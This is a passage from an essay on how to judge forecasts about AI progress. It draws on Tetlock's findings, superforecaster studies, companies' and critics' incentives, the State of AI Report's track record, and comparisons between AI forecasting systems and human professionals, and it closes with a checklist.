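Knowing who is good at short-term questions helps readers much less in judging the risk of disaster. Before the laboratory trial, Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters for the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3% among all of them and 0.18% among the 15 who predicted the trial best. But the middle half of those 15 estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, so a reader who trusted only the most accurate forecasters would still find estimates more than 70-fold apart.

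### Tetlock's experts

The belief that a forecaster's record matters more than credentials comes largely from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Between 1984 and 2003 he collected 28,000 predictions about politics and economics from 284 professors, officials, journalists and others. Tetlock reports in *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* that these predictions were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually less accurate than simple extrapolation. The forecasters typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience, according to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, but those with more experience did no better, nor did those forecasting in their own field, and expertise raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

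How the forecasters thought did make a difference. Borrowing labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called those who explain most things with one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who draw on many smaller ones "foxes". Foxes forecast better, and hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term questions within their own expertise. But formal statistical models beat every group, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*.

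Tetlock then helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence from 2011 to 2015. It drew tens of thousands of forecasters and covered roughly 500 questions. The project called its top 2% superforecasters, and they typically stayed in the top 2%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Their consistency is the best reason to take track records seriously, because luck alone would not have kept the same people at the top.

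It is less clear that superforecasters beat experts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022), from the consultancy Arb, reviewed every study the pair could find, which were surprisingly few. The best one found that forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one, an unpublished extension of another study, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters won by about 3%. The study behind the common claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30% had no group made up only of superforecasters, and part of the gap came from a better way of combining forecasts. In March 2022, three months before the tournament in which experts did better on AI, the reviewers suggested with 40% confidence that expertise might help more in machine learning.

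Tetlock's findings apply best where next year usually resembles this one. When the pace of change shifts, a long record can lead us to trust the wrong person. For example, two forecasters might estimate the chance of a dramatic advance every year, with the cautious one always saying 5% and the bold one always saying 30%. There might be only one such advance in the first 20 years, then two in the next six.

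| Period | Dramatic advances | Cautious forecaster's log score | Bold forecaster's log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 years | 1 | −4.0 | −8.0 |
| Next 6 years | 2 | −6.2 | −3.8 |
| All 26 years | 3 | −10.2 | −11.8 |

The cautious forecaster still has the better lifetime score, although the bold one is now the better guide. A reader who wants to know about next year should give more weight to the recent period. But it is just as easy to give that period too much weight, since six years is a short time and the old pace may return. Readers can look for a forecaster who revised their forecast when the pace changed, which neither of these two did.

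Since 2022, a hedgehog whose one big idea was that more computing power makes AI better would have forecast better than many foxes. This doesn't overturn Tetlock's finding that foxes forecast better on average, because some hedgehog will have the right big idea in any period. That hedgehog's successes all depend on the same idea, so they are little more evidence of skill than one correct prediction.

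### Companies and their critics

As with Mythos Preview, a company's interest in a claim is a reason to discount it, not to believe the opposite. To decide how much to discount it, a reader can ask how likely the company would be to make the claim if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that a new model is far ahead of its rivals. If its maker would announce a big lead 90% of the time when it had one and 60% of the time when it didn't, the announcement should raise her estimate to 50%. If the company also publishes a test that outsiders can rerun, and would do this 90% of the time when the claim was true but only 10% of the time when it was false, her estimate should rise from 40% to 86%. The company gains as much from being believed in both cases, but a false claim is much easier to expose when outsiders can rerun the test. Company leaders' deadlines need a separate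 discount, such as Todd's rule.

Sceptics have interests as well. Tetlock found that the forecasters with the biggest media profiles tended to forecast less accurately than their less prominent colleagues, though Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* calls the effect mild. Swedroe's *Foxes More Right Than Hedgehogs* adds that foxes are better forecasters but do less well with the media. Audiences seem to like a confident story, so anyone who makes a living from one has a reason to leave out the qualifications. A writer whose subscribers pay to read that AI is a bubble would lose some of them by announcing a change of mind, as would one whose subscribers expect superintelligence next year. Readers can ask whether either writer would have published the same article if the evidence had gone the other way. For the same reason, an admission that a writer's own audience won't like, such as Marcus's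 that he was wrong about investors, deserves extra weight.

A dispute in July 2026 shows how to treat a sceptic who has a financial interest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast*, which points out that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the AI systems were being compared with an old human score that statisticians had adjusted for newer questions.

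Good Judgment would lose business if customers believed that machines forecast as well as its staff. But the objection is sound regardless of who makes it, because anyone can check when the institute last surveyed superforecasters, and the institute lists this problem among its own caveats. The objection shows only that ForecastBench can't settle whether humans are still ahead until the institute surveys superforecasters again, which it planned to do in the autumn.

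The same standard applies to people who profit from AI forecasting. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says they are now close, and mentions that he has been working with Preseen, which makes an AI forecaster. Readers can't know how much this work influenced him, but they can check his main evidence, that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a public tournament that August.

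### Judging someone who has no record

Many people with strong opinions about AI have never made a checkable forecast, and some forecasts are about dates too far off to score. In his 2022 review of futurists, Luu looked for another way to judge people. He took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, checked predictions old enough to grade, and recorded how each person had made them. All the futurists did badly. For comparison, he added several people he remembered as more accurate.

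| Forecaster | Correct | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku, physicist | 3% | Expected computers, biotechnology and quantum physics to solve almost everything |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | 7% | Assumed that exponential trends would continue or speed up |
| Patrick Dixon, futurist | 10% | Extended existing trends, with less exaggeration |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | 50% | Knew the software industry well from the inside |
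| Bryan Caplan, economist | 100% | Bet against other people's rash predictions |

Some of these people attempted much harder predictions than others, so the percentages don't rank them by insight. Caplan's perfect score came mostly from very conservative predictions. A reader could learn from his record to turn down bad bets, but not when AI will be able to run a company.

Forecasters' methods are more useful than their scores for deciding whom to trust. Those who did badly applied a few big ideas to subjects they knew superficially, and they rarely examined their past errors. The more accurate forecasters knew their subject deeply and tended to learn from mistakes. Luu chose the successful group from memory, knowing roughly how they had done, so his comparison can't prove that their methods caused their success. But he didn't read other people's evaluations until he had nearly finished,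 and he found that he broadly agreed with Tetlock.

Trend extrapolation has worked well for AI since 2022, but Kurzweil's forecasts show how it can go wrong. In 2001 he wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. Luu puts the actual American rate at 0.2 years per year, and at half that in groups that already lived longest. Kurzweil had overstated the trend and then assumed it would accelerate. He also expected computer chips to improve ever faster, when engineers widely expected the opposite and universities taught undergraduates why.

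A reader can ask a forecaster who extends a trend what is driving it and what would make it stop. For AI, a good answer would cover the money available for computing power, the supply of chips and the training methods that have recently produced gains. A sceptic who predicts a slowdown should be able to say which of these will limit progress, and roughly when.

### What a usable record looks like

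Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% accuracy. When Luu went through the list of predictions behind that number, he put the accuracy at 7%. A published score is worth little unless readers can see the original predictions and the reason for each verdict.

The State of AI Report meets that standard better than almost anyone else in the field. Each of its yearly predictions names an event, a threshold and a deadline about a year away. The authors never change the wording afterwards, and they publish a reason for each verdict and their results by subject. If a partial hit counts as half, the predictions made from 2018 to 2024 were 75% accurate on what the AI industry would do and 63% on research, but only 38% on investment and 38% on geopolitics. The last two figures rest on four predictions each, so they are only weak evidence for trusting the report less on those subjects.

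Its authors also say that their misses are usually errors of timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. They accept that verdict because a forecast without a deadline could never be proved wrong.

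The weakness is that the authors grade their own predictions, and partial hits leave them a lot of discretion. They judged their ten predictions from 2025 to be two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Their score is 20% if partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. For all 69 predictions, the range is 48% to 67%. An outsider could remove most of this uncertainty in an afternoon or two by regrading only the 13 partial hits.

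The predictions also have no probabilities attached, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check calibration. The authors point out that they try to predict unusual events, for which a score of 48% could be impressive. To judge that, readers would need to know how likely the authors, or a betting market, had considered each event beforehand.

### Pooled forecasts and AI forecasters

A reader can use the median of many forecasts instead of choosing a pundit. In the 2022 tournament, the median beat the typical participant because people's separate errors partly cancel. But the median doesn't remove errors that forecasters share, and nearly everyone underestimated how fast AI would improve.

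One of the Good Judgment Project's most successful methods would have made that worse. Its *extremizing* algorithm averaged people's forecasts and then pushed the average away from 50%, on the theory that each person knows only part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious. This helps only if the average is already on the right side of 50%. If the method raises the odds to the power of 1.5, for example, an average of 70% becomes 78%, and an average of 10%, about what the superforecasters gave the four AI results, becomes less than 4%.

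AI systems now offer a cheap alternative. FutureSearch let Scott Alexander try its forecaster on whether Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. It consulted 212 sources in five minutes, cost $8 and gave a probability of 7%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%. The agreement is encouraging, but the three forecasts aren't independent, since both systems probably learned from much of the same text. Paleka and colleagues warn that AI forecasters may also be copying human predictions they find online.

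The best evidence on how good these systems are comes from Metaculus, which has professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. This comparison doesn't use the old human score that Good Judgment objected to. A negative number means that the ten best AI systems, working as a team, did worse than the professionals.

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
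|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, also reports that four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system. A team of all 274 systems scored −12.1, so it helps to choose forecasters by their record before pooling them. Metaculus put the plausible range for the AI team's score in the spring contest between −4.9 and 2.4, so either side could have been slightly better.

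These results concern events a few months away with clear answers, such as Metaculus's question about how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. AI systems have no comparable record of forecasting the long-term future of AI. Claude gave an imminent proof of the Riemann hypothesis a 0.05% chance, which is a reason not to assume that AI systems would do equally well on long-term questions about AI.

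Alexander ran into this limit himself when he asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. People in his movement are putting a lot of money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided that the systems were probably not good at this kind of question. He may be right, but he admits it looks bad to reject their forecasts the first time they seriously conflict with his views. His case would be stronger if, before seeing the answers, he had said which questions he would trust the systems on.

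### A checklist

- Restate the prediction with a date and a number. If its author wouldn't accept any version, give it very little weight.
- Look for the author's record on the same kind of question, and check what happened to their forecasts when the pace of change shifted.
- Count separate surprises, not correct predictions. Ten benchmarks that rose together are closer to one success than to ten.
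- See who graded the record, and how much the score depends on partial hits.
- Ask whether the author would have said the same thing if it were false. Apply this to critics as well as companies, and then check the evidence anyway.
- If there is no record, ask what is driving the predicted change, what would stop it and which past errors the author has learned from.
- Compare the forecast with the recent trend and with a pooled forecast, and decide how much you trust each before you look at its answer.
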